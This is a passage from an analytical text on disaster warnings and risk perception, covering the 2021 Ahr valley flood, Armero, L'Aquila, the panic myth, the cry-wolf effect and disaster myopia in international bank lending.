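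An extreme warning can also change what people prepare for. In March 2012 the government published a worst-case estimate for a future earthquake off southern Japan, including a 34.4-metre tsunami in the town of Kuroshio. Daimon, Nakano and colleagues (2022), in *The Noah's Ark effect*, used computer analysis of newspaper articles to study how the town prepared for disaster. Coverage rose to the level seen in places the 2011 tsunami had struck. It focused more on surviving the event, especially through residents' own evacuation drills, than on matters such as recovery and mourning.

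Daimon and colleagues called this the "Noah's Ark effect", in contrast to the cry-wolf effect, because the frightening estimate had led people to prepare intensely for one part of a disaster and neglect others. Their evidence comes from newspapers, so it is a better guide to what people in Kuroshio discussed than to how many would reach high ground in time.

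## The Ahr valley, 2021: a flood far beyond the expected range

Like the tsunami simulation for Kamaishi, the official flood maps for Germany's Ahr valley showed a smaller flood than one that had already happened there. The Ahr is a shallow, 86 km long river that winds through steep hills in Rhineland-Palatinate and joins the Rhine at Sinzig. On the night of 14 July 2021, it rose about 10 metres above the ground in the narrowest part of the valley. Rhein-Zeitung's *Ministerium reicht Disziplinarklage gegen Ex-Landrat ein* (2026) reports 136 deaths in the state. No flood had killed so many people in Germany since the North Sea storm surge of 1962.

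### The night of 14 July

Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021*, report that the European Flood Awareness System and the German weather service had predicted the storm since Sunday 11 July, three days ahead. On Monday the neighbouring district of Euskirchen warned its residents to expect 200 mm of rain. The district of Ahrweiler, which covers most of the valley, sent its first app alert on Wednesday afternoon.

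The state's forecasters predicted the Ahr's level at a gauge in Altenahr, where a 100-year flood would reach about 3.7 metres. Their prediction passed 5 metres on Wednesday afternoon, dropped to about 4 metres in the early evening, then climbed to almost 7. Meanwhile, the state environment ministry told the press that there was no threat of an extreme flood. At about 8:45 p.m. the gauge sent its last reading, 5.75 metres, before the flood destroyed it. Towns downstream then had no measurement of the water coming towards them.

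| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:34 p.m. | First app alert: local flooding; avoid cellars, underground garages and riverbanks |
| 5:40 p.m. | The district's emergency team takes charge |
| 7:35 p.m. | Second app alert: the Ahr is forecast to pass 5 metres |
| 8:30 p.m. | Houses around Altenahr are half under water |
| About 9 p.m. | The team recognises the danger to the lower valley |
| About 10 p.m. | It declares the highest alarm level |
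| 11:09 p.m. | The district tells people within 50 metres of the river to leave |
| 11:30 p.m. to midnight | Crews receive an order to evacuate the area around a care home in Sinzig |
| About 2 a.m. | The flood wave reaches the care home |

The fullest account of the emergency team's work is the state justice minister's summary of the prosecutors' findings, *Ergebnis der Ermittlungen der Staatsanwaltschaft Koblenz im Zusammenhang mit der Flutkatastrophe* (2024). The team expected a "normal" storm and planned to pump out cellars, lay sandbags, and warn residents to clear their cellars and move their cars. It had no duty roster, so attendance was a matter of chance. Most emergency calls went to a control centre in Koblenz, mobile reception in the team's rooms was very poor, and crews on the river were too busy to send regular reports. Jürgen Pföhler, the elected head of the district, was present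 only from about 7 to 8 p.m. More than an hour passed between the highest alarm level and the call for residents to leave, partly because the team had to reach absent people by phone or email.

Thieken and colleagues judge that the call came too late, when leaving was already dangerous. Helicopters rescued more than 330 people from roofs and trees.

Twelve residents of the Sinzig care home for people with disabilities drowned. A representative of the association that ran it told a Bundestag committee that the late warning was the only cause, according to *Kurzprotokoll 48 Sitzung*. But in the prosecutors' timeline, crews had at least two hours between the evacuation order and the wave. Firefighters reached the home at about 2 a.m., and prosecutors thought that half an hour more might have been enough. The residents depended on others to move them, so their view of the risk hardly mattered.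 The home stood inside the official 100-year flood zone, so the maps, though inadequate, had shown the danger there.

### How the flood came to look impossible

Estimates of how often large floods occur depend on which past floods they include. Regular measurements at Altenahr began only in the 1940s, and the largest flood they recorded before 2021 peaked at 236 cubic metres per second in June 2016. Much larger floods had struck in 1804 and 1910. Thomas Roggenkamp and Jürgen Herget reconstructed their peaks from old high-water marks and the shape of the valley, and published the results in 2014.

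Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, calculated how including the historical floods changes estimates of flood hazard. The reconstructed peaks, scaled to Altenahr, are about 500 m³/s for 1910 and 1,090 m³/s for 1804, with a range of 850 to 1,440 m³/s for 1804. The 2021 flood probably peaked between 1,000 and 1,200 m³/s, roughly the same as in 1804. Roggenkamp, in *Hochwasser im Ahrtal*, estimates that the 1804 peak was slightly higher.

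The researchers fitted a standard statistical curve for extreme events to the yearly peaks, first using only the gauge record and then adding five historical floods.

| Estimate for Altenahr | Gauge record only, 1946–2019 | With historical floods (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood | 227 m³/s | 315 m³/s (269 to 365) |
| 1,000-year flood | 322 m³/s | 609 m³/s (465 to 795) |
| Return period of the 2021 flood | Over 100 million years | About 8,700 years (2,600 to 58,700) |

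Even a return period of 8,700 years is hard to believe, because it would imply only about a 2.5% chance of another such flood in the previous 217 years, and there was one in 1804. Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that the curve mixes two kinds of flood. Most yearly peaks on the Ahr come in winter, but the greatest floods, including those of 1804, 1910 and 2021, came in summer and may have had different causes. A curve fitted mainly to ordinary winter floods gives little information about how often the great summer floods occur. Two floods of about this size in 218 years suggest an interval of a century or a few centuries, although two events are too few for a reliable estimate.

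German states also publish a map of an "extreme" flood. Rhineland-Palatinate calculated the flow for the Ahr's map by multiplying the 100-year flow by 1.26, which gives 286 m³/s based on the gauge record. Three floods since 1804 have exceeded that. The map showed relatively little danger to built-up areas in the town of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, yet 69 of the district's 134 identified dead had lived in the town. When Vorogushyn and colleagues simulated the 1804 flood, the water covered almost the whole area that flooded in 2021. Debris that blocked bridges in 2021 helps to explain the additional flooding that year.

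National guidance recommended using historical floods in the statistics but did not require it for hazard maps. If the state had followed that advice and kept the same multiplier, the "extreme" flow would have risen only to 397 m³/s, little more than a third of the 2021 peak. For an adequate map, the state would have had to draw the 1804 flood itself, as the researchers now recommend. They consider it speculative whether a better map would have changed decisions that night.

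### Expecting another 2016

In the Ahr valley, the obvious comparison for a flood warning was the flood of 2016. *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023), an article in the district's yearbook, explains that people saw the 2016 flood as the flood of the century and that the state environment agency officially classed it as one. Someone whose house had come through it could reasonably think that no worse flood would come. The second app alert forecast a level of more than 5 metres, about 1.3 metres above a 100-year flood. That sounds like the 2016 flood with somewhat deeper water, but the flow that arrived was more than four times as large.

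The advice issued with the alert also suited a smaller flood. Thieken and colleagues write that people were told to avoid cellars, underground garages and flooded streets, and to clear drains. The prosecutors' account adds ground-floor flats to the places to avoid. Neither account includes advice to leave the valley floor.

The 2016 flood is therefore a plausible reason for the weak response, as Camille was on the Mississippi coast, but nobody has measured how many people in the valley reasoned this way. The survey by Thieken and colleagues provides some evidence against this explanation. Respondents who had been through earlier floods were more likely to have received an official warning, felt more confident about how to protect themselves, and thought their precautions had reduced the damage more. But these are survivors' own ratings, and knowing how to keep water out of a cellar helps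 little when the water reaches the upper floor.

### What residents knew

Thieken and colleagues ran the survey online in the weeks after the flood, from late August to mid-October 2021. They analysed answers from 423 people in Rhineland-Palatinate and 892 in North Rhine-Westphalia, the other badly affected state.

- **Receiving a warning.** In Rhineland-Palatinate 29% had received none, and in North Rhine-Westphalia 35%. In Germany's slow river floods of 2006, 2011 and 2013 the share was mostly 5 to 10%.
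- **Expecting a severe flood.** Among those warned, only 15% expected widespread flooding with danger to life. Afterwards 86% said the size of the flood had greatly surprised them.
- **Knowing what to do.** Of those warned, 46% said they had not known how to protect themselves and their household.

About half of the people who received a warning rated it highly credible, and only 9% found it hard to believe. The share who took no emergency action was also low, and similar to that in other floods. In terms of the Protective Action Decision Model, most people accepted that the threat was real but misjudged what it would do to them. If people had generally refused to believe in danger, more of them would have doubted the warning and failed to act.

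Some circumstances encouraged people to discount the warnings. Parts of the region had received warnings of heavy rain the week before but had no serious flooding, and some respondents were tired of COVID-19 notices from Germany's most popular warning app.

The researchers recruited survey respondents mainly through Facebook and local newspapers. Only two respondents from Rhineland-Palatinate were over 80, although old people were heavily overrepresented among the dead. The survey also covers both states, so it is not a sample of the Ahr valley alone.

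### Residents' mistakes and officials' failures

The prosecutors' findings contain the best evidence that some residents discounted the danger. A "not inconsiderable" share of those who died had heard a warning from firefighters or other crews, but refused to leave or went back for possessions. Crews described people who stood ankle-deep in water and still would not go. At a campsite in Dorsel, some campers returned to their caravans for belongings and others stayed, hoping the situation would remain manageable. Many of the dead were in cellars or underground garages.

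Prosecutors gave no count of these deaths, and for many of the victims they could not establish how they had died. Some people were asleep, could not walk far, or never received a warning, so they had not refused to act. Going into a cellar is also weaker evidence of recklessness than it seems, because the emergency team had itself planned to get residents to clear their cellars and move their cars. Residents who did this late in the evening were taking precautions suited to the flood that officials had expected.

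The prosecutors found serious failures in the district administration. Pföhler had not set up an administrative crisis staff, the command system was inadequate, and some warnings were too late and not clear enough. But they closed the case in April 2024. Under German law, they would have had to prove that proper action would almost certainly have saved particular people, and showing that it would have reduced the risk was not enough. Their expert could not establish this for any victim. He also thought that a mass evacuation was no longer feasible by the time the danger was recognisable, and might have led to more deaths. Earlier warnings would probably have reduced the number of deaths, and the decision does not rule this out.

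A state parliamentary inquiry, set up in September 2021, looked beyond criminal liability and went through more than a million electronic files. In 2022 it learned of videos that a police helicopter crew had filmed over the flooded valley that night, and Roger Lewentz, the state's interior minister, resigned. The governing parties emphasised the district's failures, while the opposition also held state officials responsible. Aussiedlerbote's *Thousands of pages on disaster* quotes one opposition member, Stephan Wefelscheid, who spoke of a "failure of state structures in the broader sense".

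The parents of a young woman who died tried to force a prosecution of Pföhler and the emergency team's leader. In May 2026 an appeal court in Koblenz rejected their 4,156-page application because it did not set out the facts in a self-contained account (Burhoff, *StPO II*, 2026). The court therefore did not decide whether the two men were to blame. In July the family's lawyer was prepared to go to the Federal Constitutional Court (Rhein-Zeitung, *Opferanwalt Hecken ist bereit zum Gang nach Karlsruhe*, 2026). The state has since brought a disciplinary action to strip Pföhler of his pension, but as of 3 December 2026 the court in Trier had not set a hearing date (Rhein-Zeitung, *Gericht*, 2026).

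### Phone alerts in Germany, Spain and Texas

Only about 18% of Ahrweiler's residents had subscribed to KATWARN, the app that carried the district's alerts. Germany tested a cell broadcast system in December 2022 and introduced it in February 2023. Phone masts send a message to every compatible phone within range, without an app or registration, and it arrives even when calls have overloaded the network. The system still needs working masts and charged phones, and the flood cut power and telecommunications in many places. That may be why the residents whom Thieken and colleagues surveyed also strongly favoured sirens. Cell broadcast could have reached many of the people who had no warning in 2021, but the messages would have contained the same advice about cellars and drains.

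Spain already had cell broadcast when floods struck the province of Valencia on 29 October 2024 and killed more than 220 people. The national weather agency issued its highest warning at about 7:30 in the morning, and the University of Valencia had cancelled classes. The regional government caused most of the delay in people's response by not sending a phone alert until 8:11 p.m., when water had already filled streets and underground garages. The alert told people to avoid travelling but did not tell them to go upstairs. Little rain had fallen in several of the worst-hit towns, so residents saw no sign of danger until the water arrived from the hills.

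In the Texas Hill Country, by contrast, the first phone alert went out before the worst of the flood. At 1:14 a.m. on 4 July 2025, the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for part of Kerr County that triggered mobile phone alerts. The Guadalupe River rose more than 20 feet within a few hours. More than 130 people died across the region, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp. Most people were asleep, mobile coverage along the river was patchy, and the campers were not allowed phones. Local officials were slow to add their own warnings. The danger was well known, because a flood on the same river had killed ten teenagers from another camp in 1987. The county had considered a siren system years before the 2025 flood but had failed to get a grant for it.

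## Armero and L'Aquila: officials who feared causing panic

In Valencia and the Ahr valley, officials warned people late. One explanation for such delays is that officials believe the panic myth, the idea that people usually panic when they are warned or in danger. Most disaster research contradicts this idea, but an official who believes it may think a soft warning is safer than a frank one. Writers on disasters often cite the cases of Armero, a Colombian town that a volcano destroyed in 1985, and L'Aquila, an Italian city that an earthquake struck in 2009. In both, people in authority reassured residents shortly before the disaster.

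### Armero, 1985

Armero was a farming town of about 29,000 people where the Lagunillas river leaves the Andes. Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano, stands upstream. An eruption can melt its ice and send a lahar, a fast flow of mud and rock, down the river valleys. In 1845 a lahar killed about 1,000 people and crossed the land where Armero was later built. Nobody alive in 1985 remembered it, and a Colombian civil defence booklet from that year described about a dozen hazards without mentioning volcanoes.

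The volcano, Nevado del Ruiz, became restless in November 1984. In March 1985 a United Nations seismologist advised Colombia to install instruments, draw a hazard map and plan an evacuation, but little happened until a steam eruption on 11 September. The national geological institute, INGEOMINAS, finished a preliminary map on 7 October that showed mud covering all of Armero. Its report put the chance of catastrophic lahars (volcanic mudflows) at 100% if Ruiz erupted. A national newspaper printed a version of the map on its front page on 9 October.

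Some officials thought the map was too alarming. National Academies Press' *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, a chapter of a 1991 report by American investigators, describes members of Congress and local officials who feared that people would panic if they knew the real risk. The investigators found no sign that the information campaign had frightened anyone. UN officials reported "fear if not panic" in Manizales after the September eruption, but ash had just fallen on the city, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a map.

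| Time on 13 November | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:06 p.m. | Steam explosion; ash reaches Armero about two hours later |
| 5 p.m. | The regional emergency committee meets and has police stations alerted |
| About 6 p.m. | A priest reassures people at mass; local radio urges calm |
| About 7:30 p.m. | The regional Red Cross reportedly tells its Armero office to evacuate the town |
| 9:08 p.m. | The main eruption begins and melts part of the ice cap |
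| 9:45 p.m. | The regional civil defence director learns of the eruption and cannot reach Armero by radio |
| Shortly after 11 p.m. | The lahar reaches Armero |

The lahars killed about 23,000 people, more than 20,000 of them in Armero. The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) estimates that local officials had up to an hour and three-quarters to sound a general alarm. Many residents could have walked to high ground in less than half an hour.

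It is less clear that fear of panic explains the silence. People could see ash falling, and staying calm and indoors was reasonable advice for that. A thunderstorm then hid the sound of the volcano and cut the electricity. Officials told the National Research Council's team that many people had expected only ash or an ordinary flood.

Accounts of the mayor, Ramón Antonio Rodríguez, differ. USGS's *Lessons Learned from the Armero, Colombia Tragedy* (2009) reports that he and the priest assured people that they were safe for the night. The Bogotá Post's *Colombia marks 40 years since deadliest volcano eruption in a century* says he had repeatedly lobbied the state governor to prepare and to remove a natural dam above the town. Both could be true, since Rodríguez had feared a flood from the dam but reportedly imagined that night that the mud would move slowly and leave plenty of time. When the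 lahar reached him, he was telling someone by radio that he saw little danger.

In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, Voight (1990) blames "cumulative human error". He argues that the government acted responsibly on the whole but would not accept the economic or political harm of an early evacuation or a false alarm, and that scientists could not tell it when the volcano would erupt. Officials had scheduled a meeting on 15 November to improve the town's emergency plan, but the volcano erupted two days before. Voight's explanation fits the evening of the eruption better than fear of panic does. The regional committee wanted Armero to prepare for evacuation, and the National Research Council describes misunderstanding and failed radio calls rather than anyone holding back an alarm to prevent a stampede.

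### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes had shaken L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months before the disaster. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was using measurements of radon gas to predict larger ones, and a false prediction for the nearby town of Sulmona had alarmed people there. On 31 March 2009 Italy's Civil Protection Department held a meeting in L'Aquila of its expert commission on major risks. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the department, had described the meeting as a "media operation" in a phone call that police recorded.

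Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, said in a television interview before the meeting that there was "no danger" because the small shocks were releasing energy. When the interviewer suggested a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local one.

The statement about energy was wrong. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the magnitude 6.3 earthquake that followed released about 2,000 times as much as the largest earlier shock, which was about magnitude 4.1. No plausible number of small shocks could have released that much. A swarm of them makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely in the short term.

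The earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, after two noticeable shocks in the preceding hours, and killed 309 people. Many families in L'Aquila customarily went outside after a tremor and spent the night in a square or a car. Relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors because of the official reassurance. If they were right, the reassurance did more harm than saying nothing would have, because it persuaded people to give up a precaution they already took.

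Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and the six experts with manslaughter. According to Eos, the charges covered 29 of the deaths and alleged that the seven had assessed the risk inadequately and falsely reassured the public. News reports often described the case instead as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake. In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi sentenced all seven to six years in prison. In his 943-page explanation, quoted in Physics World, he criticised their "conscious and uncritical" part in the media operation.

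In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which was suspended (Mackinnon, 2014). According to The Scientist, the judges held that only De Bernardinis's words had a proven link to what some of the victims did. He had made his claim on television, which the experts had not done. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that Italy's highest court upheld both outcomes a year later.

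Although an Italian court had convicted an official for persuading people to stay inside, a civil judge in 2022 held victims of one collapsed building partly responsible for their deaths. The judge cut the compensation by 30%, reasoning that it had been imprudent to stay indoors after the night's earlier shocks.

Officials had an option between reassuring people and evacuating the city. Thomas van Stiphout and co-workers (2010) calculated that the chance of a large earthquake was too low to justify a general evacuation. The department could have said that the danger was small but higher than usual, that nobody could rule out a large earthquake, and that people in old masonry houses had good reason to keep going outside after a tremor.

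### What counts as panic

Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of disaster sociology, defined panic in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by "nonsocial and nonrational flight". One of his examples was a woman who thought a bomb had hit her house and ran out without her baby. He argued that panic arises when people think they may be trapped and feel powerless and alone. Neither fear alone nor running from a fire meets his definition. The 11 September evacuees who reported overwhelming fear or panic were describing a feeling, and most people who feel that way still behave sensibly.

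Quarantelli drew on interviews that University of Chicago researchers had conducted after disasters. The Disaster Research Center, which he helped found in 1963, later sent teams to hundreds more. In these field studies, panic flight was rare, and when it occurred, it usually involved few people and ended quickly.

In *Fire in a Crowded Theater* (1988), Norris Johnson tested the idea on a disaster that seemed very likely to produce panic, the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. He analysed police interviews with survivors. More than 1,000 people were in the main showroom when a busboy took the microphone, told them about the fire and pointed out the exits. Most walked out in an orderly way. People began to push and climb over one another only when smoke and flames reached the room, and even then many helped family, friends and strangers. Staff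 had known about the fire for several minutes before the announcement, so an earlier warning might have let more people out before the pushing began.

Survivors may describe their own conduct generously, and the people who died nearest the exits could not give their accounts. But witnesses described pushing and screaming in the interviews, so they were not hiding all disorder.

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) ask how panic relates to people in power, who may fear it, cause it or panic themselves. The phrase "elite panic" comes from this work, and other writers, including Rebecca Solnit, have adopted it. Colombian politicians' complaints about the hazard map are an example of elites fearing panic. The idea is useful for sorting cases, but Clarke and Chess support it with examples rather than a count, and they call their argument "evocative, not definitive".

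Official inquiries provide some further evidence. *Crowd facilities, management and communications in disasters* (Sime, 1999) finds a pattern of late warnings in crowd disasters and links it to misconceptions about panic. Because inquiries mostly examine emergencies that went badly, they cannot show how often officials delay a warning and nobody is hurt.

### An experiment in an underground station

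Proulx and Sime (1991), in *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency*, compared warnings by running five evacuations of an underground station in Newcastle, England, and telling passengers something different each time. They modelled the scenario on the 1987 King's Cross fire in London.

| Warning | People at the foot of the escalators began to move after | Station clear after |
|---|---|---|
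| Alarm bell only | 9 min | Almost 15 min; some people did not leave |
| Staff giving directions | 3 min | 8 min |
| Brief announcement to evacuate | 7 min 40 s | 10 min 30 s |
| Staff and more detailed announcements | 1 min 30 s | 6 min 45 s |
| Detailed announcements on what was wrong and where to go | 1 min | 5 min 45 s |

With the brief announcement, passengers upstairs started moving quickly, but those below stood at the foot of the escalators. They knew they should leave, but not where the danger was or which way to go. The detailed announcements included this information, which cut the time passengers spent milling around, and nobody panicked.

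Proulx and Sime ran each version of the experiment only once, with different passengers, and staff had more practice by the end. In the last run, some people left by train, which helped to clear the station. There was also no smoke, so the results are stronger evidence that information makes people leave faster than that frightened people stay calm. Still, practice alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 15 minutes and 6.

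Some emergency services now give the public very bad news plainly. McCaffrey praises Australian bushfire alerts that named towns and told residents that it was "too late to leave" and that they should seek shelter. Such a message may frighten people, but it stops them from driving into a fire.

### When flight kills people

Fear of a crowd's reaction is sometimes justified. In August 2005, a rumour of a suicide bomber spread among pilgrims on a bridge in Baghdad, and nearly 1,000 people died in the crush or drowned. In Turin in 2017, a false alarm caused a panic that injured more than 1,500 people among football fans watching a match in a square.

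Researchers usually explain crushes by crowd density and the layout of the exits. People at the back push forward because they cannot see that those in front have nowhere to go, so a crush can happen without anyone losing self-control. In Baghdad, running would have been rational if there had been a bomber. By Quarantelli's definition, many of these deaths did not involve panic. That conclusion is fair, but it does not help an official decide what to announce on a packed bridge. The finding that panic is rare supports telling people the truth early, while they still have room to move, but an announcement in a dense crowd can still be dangerous.

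Over a wider area, the main danger is that too many people leave. During the evacuation for Hurricane Rita in 2005, cars sat for hours in extreme heat, and a bus carrying nursing home residents caught fire near Dallas, killing 23. At Three Mile Island, the governor had advised only pregnant women and young children within five miles to go, but about 144,000 people left. Geographers call such departures by people who were not advised to go an "evacuation shadow". Most people in both cases packed, took their families and drove away rather than fleeing blindly, but they left places where staying would have been safer or no worse. More precise advice about who should stay would have helped more than a softer warning.

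### The Hawaii missile alert, 2018

Hawaii's false missile alert was a severe test of how people respond to a frightening message about an unprecedented event. At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday, 13 January 2018, a state employee mistakenly sent phones across Hawaii an official alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. The alert told people to seek shelter immediately and said that this was not a drill. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

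Sarah DeYoung and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 400 people who had been in Hawaii during the false missile alert of 2018. Many looked for confirmation, called family or tried to work out where to shelter, which is hard in a state where few houses have basements. Some did nothing because they thought they would die anyway. Videos showed people running and adults lowering children into a storm drain. One man had a heart attack soon after calling his children to say goodbye. But there was no known mass flight or fatal crush.

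The Hawaii alert is weaker evidence about how people respond to a warning to evacuate a whole city, because residents had nowhere to drive to and advice to shelter does not draw people towards the same exits. But it shows that a large population can believe it may be minutes from a nuclear attack and mostly respond by milling. Many people also wanted instructions that the message lacked.

### False alarms

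A better reason for caution about issuing warnings is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Most research on it concerns tornadoes in the United States, where about three-quarters of warnings are false alarms. Findings on the size of the effect are mixed.

- **Deaths.** Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher.
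- **Reported behaviour.** Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed about 800 people. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, but they did not perceive their warnings as less accurate.
- **A larger survey.** Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. A county's actual false alarms did not predict protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to shelter.
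- **An experiment.** LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide night after night whether to treat roads against ice. Many false alarms made them trust and follow the advice less, but a small reduction in false alarms made little difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved their decisions more.

Simmons and Sutter's study has the advantage of measuring deaths instead of what people say they did, but counties with more false alarms may differ in other ways that a statistical model misses. Trainor and colleagues' result raises the same concern, since it is hard to see how false alarms that people have not noticed could make them complacent. Only the experiment can establish cause, but its participants faced a small penalty every few minutes, whereas a town may wait decades for a second eruption. Together, the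 studies suggest that false alarms do make people more complacent, but the effect is probably modest and easily outweighed by other influences.

In 2023 officials raised the alert level at Nevado del Ruiz and asked people near the volcano to leave. Medina (2023), in *Despite rumblings, Colombia volcano survivor skeptical of repeat disaster*, reports that many of the 57,000 residents of the danger zone refused, including William Suarez, who had survived the 1985 disaster. No major eruption followed, and officials lowered the alert after about three months. By contrast, Eos reports that in 1989 scientists told residents that an eruption was imminent and they needed to evacuate, and that nobody died when it came.

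A rough calculation shows when the cry-wolf effect should stop an official from warning a town like Armero. Suppose a lahar would kill 22,000 people, everyone obeys the first alarm, and if no lahar comes on the night of the alarm, there is a 25% chance of one later. If the chance that night is 1%, an alarm saves 220 lives on average. A false alarm would cancel that gain if it made 4% of the town ignore the next one. If the chance that night is 10%, an alarm saves 2,200 lives on average, and about 44% of the town would have to ignore the next one to cancel the gain. None of the tornado studies suggests that a single false alarm has an effect that large.

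So officials in Colombia had some reason to hesitate in October, when the volcano might have stayed quiet for months, but much less after the explosion on the afternoon of 13 November. By 9:45 that night the volcano had erupted, and officials had their own map of where the mud would go.

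## Banking crises: how calm years lower the estimated risk

Like the people of Armero, most of the bankers who lent to Latin America in the 1970s had no memory of the last disaster. About two-thirds of the region's countries had defaulted on their foreign debt in the 1930s, according to *Alternative Outcomes of the Latin American Debt Crisis*. Lenders who forget about defaults lend more, which makes the next wave of defaults more likely and larger, whereas forgetting about a volcano does not make it more likely to erupt.

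Disaster myopia is the tendency to underestimate the chance of a financial crash as time passes since the last one. Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring, finance professors at the University of Pennsylvania, set out the theory in 1984. They applied it to foreign loans in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (1986). Their theory combines two mental shortcuts. People who use the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, and crashes get harder to recall as the years pass. Managers who use the threshold heuristic save their attention by treating any small enough chance as zero. Together, these lead banks to take on more risk the longer a calm period lasts, and eventually to stop allowing for a crash at all.

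### Loans to developing countries before 1982

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other countries soon followed. At the end of that year, nine of the biggest US banks had loans and other claims on Mexico worth 45% of their capital, which absorbs losses before a bank fails, and claims on Brazil worth another 49%. Eight of the ten largest US banks had lent more than their equity to five countries that were struggling to pay, and three had lent more than twice their equity.

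Foreign loans looked safer than domestic ones in the 1970s. From 1971 to 1980, Citibank's losses averaged 0.29% of its foreign loans and 0.70% of its domestic loans. But losses on foreign lending tend to come all at once. Almost none of the roughly 800 foreign bond issues sold in the United States in the 1920s missed a payment during that decade, yet by 1937, 84% of them were at least partly in default. Ten years of low losses were therefore weak evidence that foreign lending was safe.

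Bankers had reasons to think the experience of the 1930s no longer applied, such as the creation of the International Monetary Fund. Banks also lent for short periods, expecting to get their money back at the first sign of trouble. That can work for one well-informed bank, but not for all of them, because a country can rarely repay all its lenders at once. Banks routinely made loans without adequate figures for how much a country already owed. Guttentag and Herring regard this as a symptom of disaster myopia, since a lender who took default seriously would have wanted those figures.

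The evidence is mixed on whether bankers' estimates of the risk fell. The economist Sebastian Edwards inferred these estimates from the extra interest that banks charged five Latin American countries between 1976 and 1980. The implied chance of default fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, rose slightly for Brazil and rose clearly for Venezuela. Competition could also have pushed interest rates down without bankers thinking the loans were safer. In a survey of international banks, 70% said aggressive pricing by newcomers was a very important pressure on their margins.

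Banks kept lending to troubled countries until shortly before the crisis. Guttentag and Herring attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to reject evidence that they have made a bad decision. However, banks with large outstanding loans also had a sensible reason to lend more, since new loans might prevent a default on the old ones.

Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can prove disaster myopia, even after a crash, because nobody knows how likely the crash really was. But their own warnings came before the crisis. In May 1980 they wrote that the risk had probably grown, and in June 1981 they argued in a public debate with a Citibank economist that a global debt crisis was looming.

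### How a sensible learner grows complacent

A lender can become less worried without using any mental shortcut. Suppose the chance of a crash is the same number, p, every year, and each year is independent. The lender starts with no idea what p is, and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a "uniform prior"). For any given p, the chance of seeing n years without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule tells the lender to weight each possible p by that figure. The estimated chance of a crash next year is the weighted average:

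**∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)**

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The first equals 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the second equals 1/(n + 1).

| Years without a crash | Estimated chance next year | The lender can be 95% sure that p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3% | 39% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 13% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 6% |

Lowering the estimate in this way is ordinary learning, like the homeowner's after several near misses. Guttentag and Herring write in a footnote that when crashes are very far apart, a Bayesian learner's estimate also falls with time and eventually reaches zero. But with a uniform prior the estimate never reaches zero, so it takes something like the threshold heuristic for someone who thinks a crash is unlikely to start treating it as impossible.

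A careful learner would also use the whole record instead of starting again after each crash. With k crashes in n years, the estimated chance of a crash each year is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If a country had four crashes in 50 years and then 50 calm years, the full record gives 4.9%, while counting only the calm years gives 1.9%. The full-record estimate was 9.6% before the calm years, which are a good reason to lower it. The gap between the 4.9% and 1.9% estimates is closer than this fall to what Guttentag and Herring mean by myopia.

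Even an estimate based on the full record can be badly wrong if the record is short. If the true chance of a crash is 4% a year, 44% of 20-year periods will pass without one. A banker could spend half a career in such a period and learn little about whether the risk is 1% or 4%. Data from other countries and earlier centuries would help if they are comparable.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same. Guttentag and Herring compare banking with a plain that floods once in 25 years on average. If the land and climate are stable, several centuries of records give a good estimate of the risk. Economies change too much between crashes for past records to be as reliable. In banking, calm years can also raise the true risk even as they lower the estimate, because lenders respond to the calm by lending more and borrowers by taking on more debt.

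Competition makes it harder for a cautious lender to act on a correct estimate. After 40 calm years, the formula gives a 2.4% chance of default in the next year. If a default would cost half the loan, the lender needs about 1.2 percentage points of extra interest a year to break even. A rival that treats the risk as zero can charge 1.2 points less and do well every year until the default. At least a thousand banks were active in the international market in 1980, so a cautious lender usually faced such a rival. Some AI companies now describe similar competitive pressure.

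### The years people have lived through

Investors seem to give extra weight to the years they have experienced. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel tested this in *Depression Babies* (2011), using surveys of US households from 1960 to 2007. They calculated a weighted average of the stock returns during each person's life and controlled for age and survey year. People who had lived through poor returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares, and more pessimistic about future returns.

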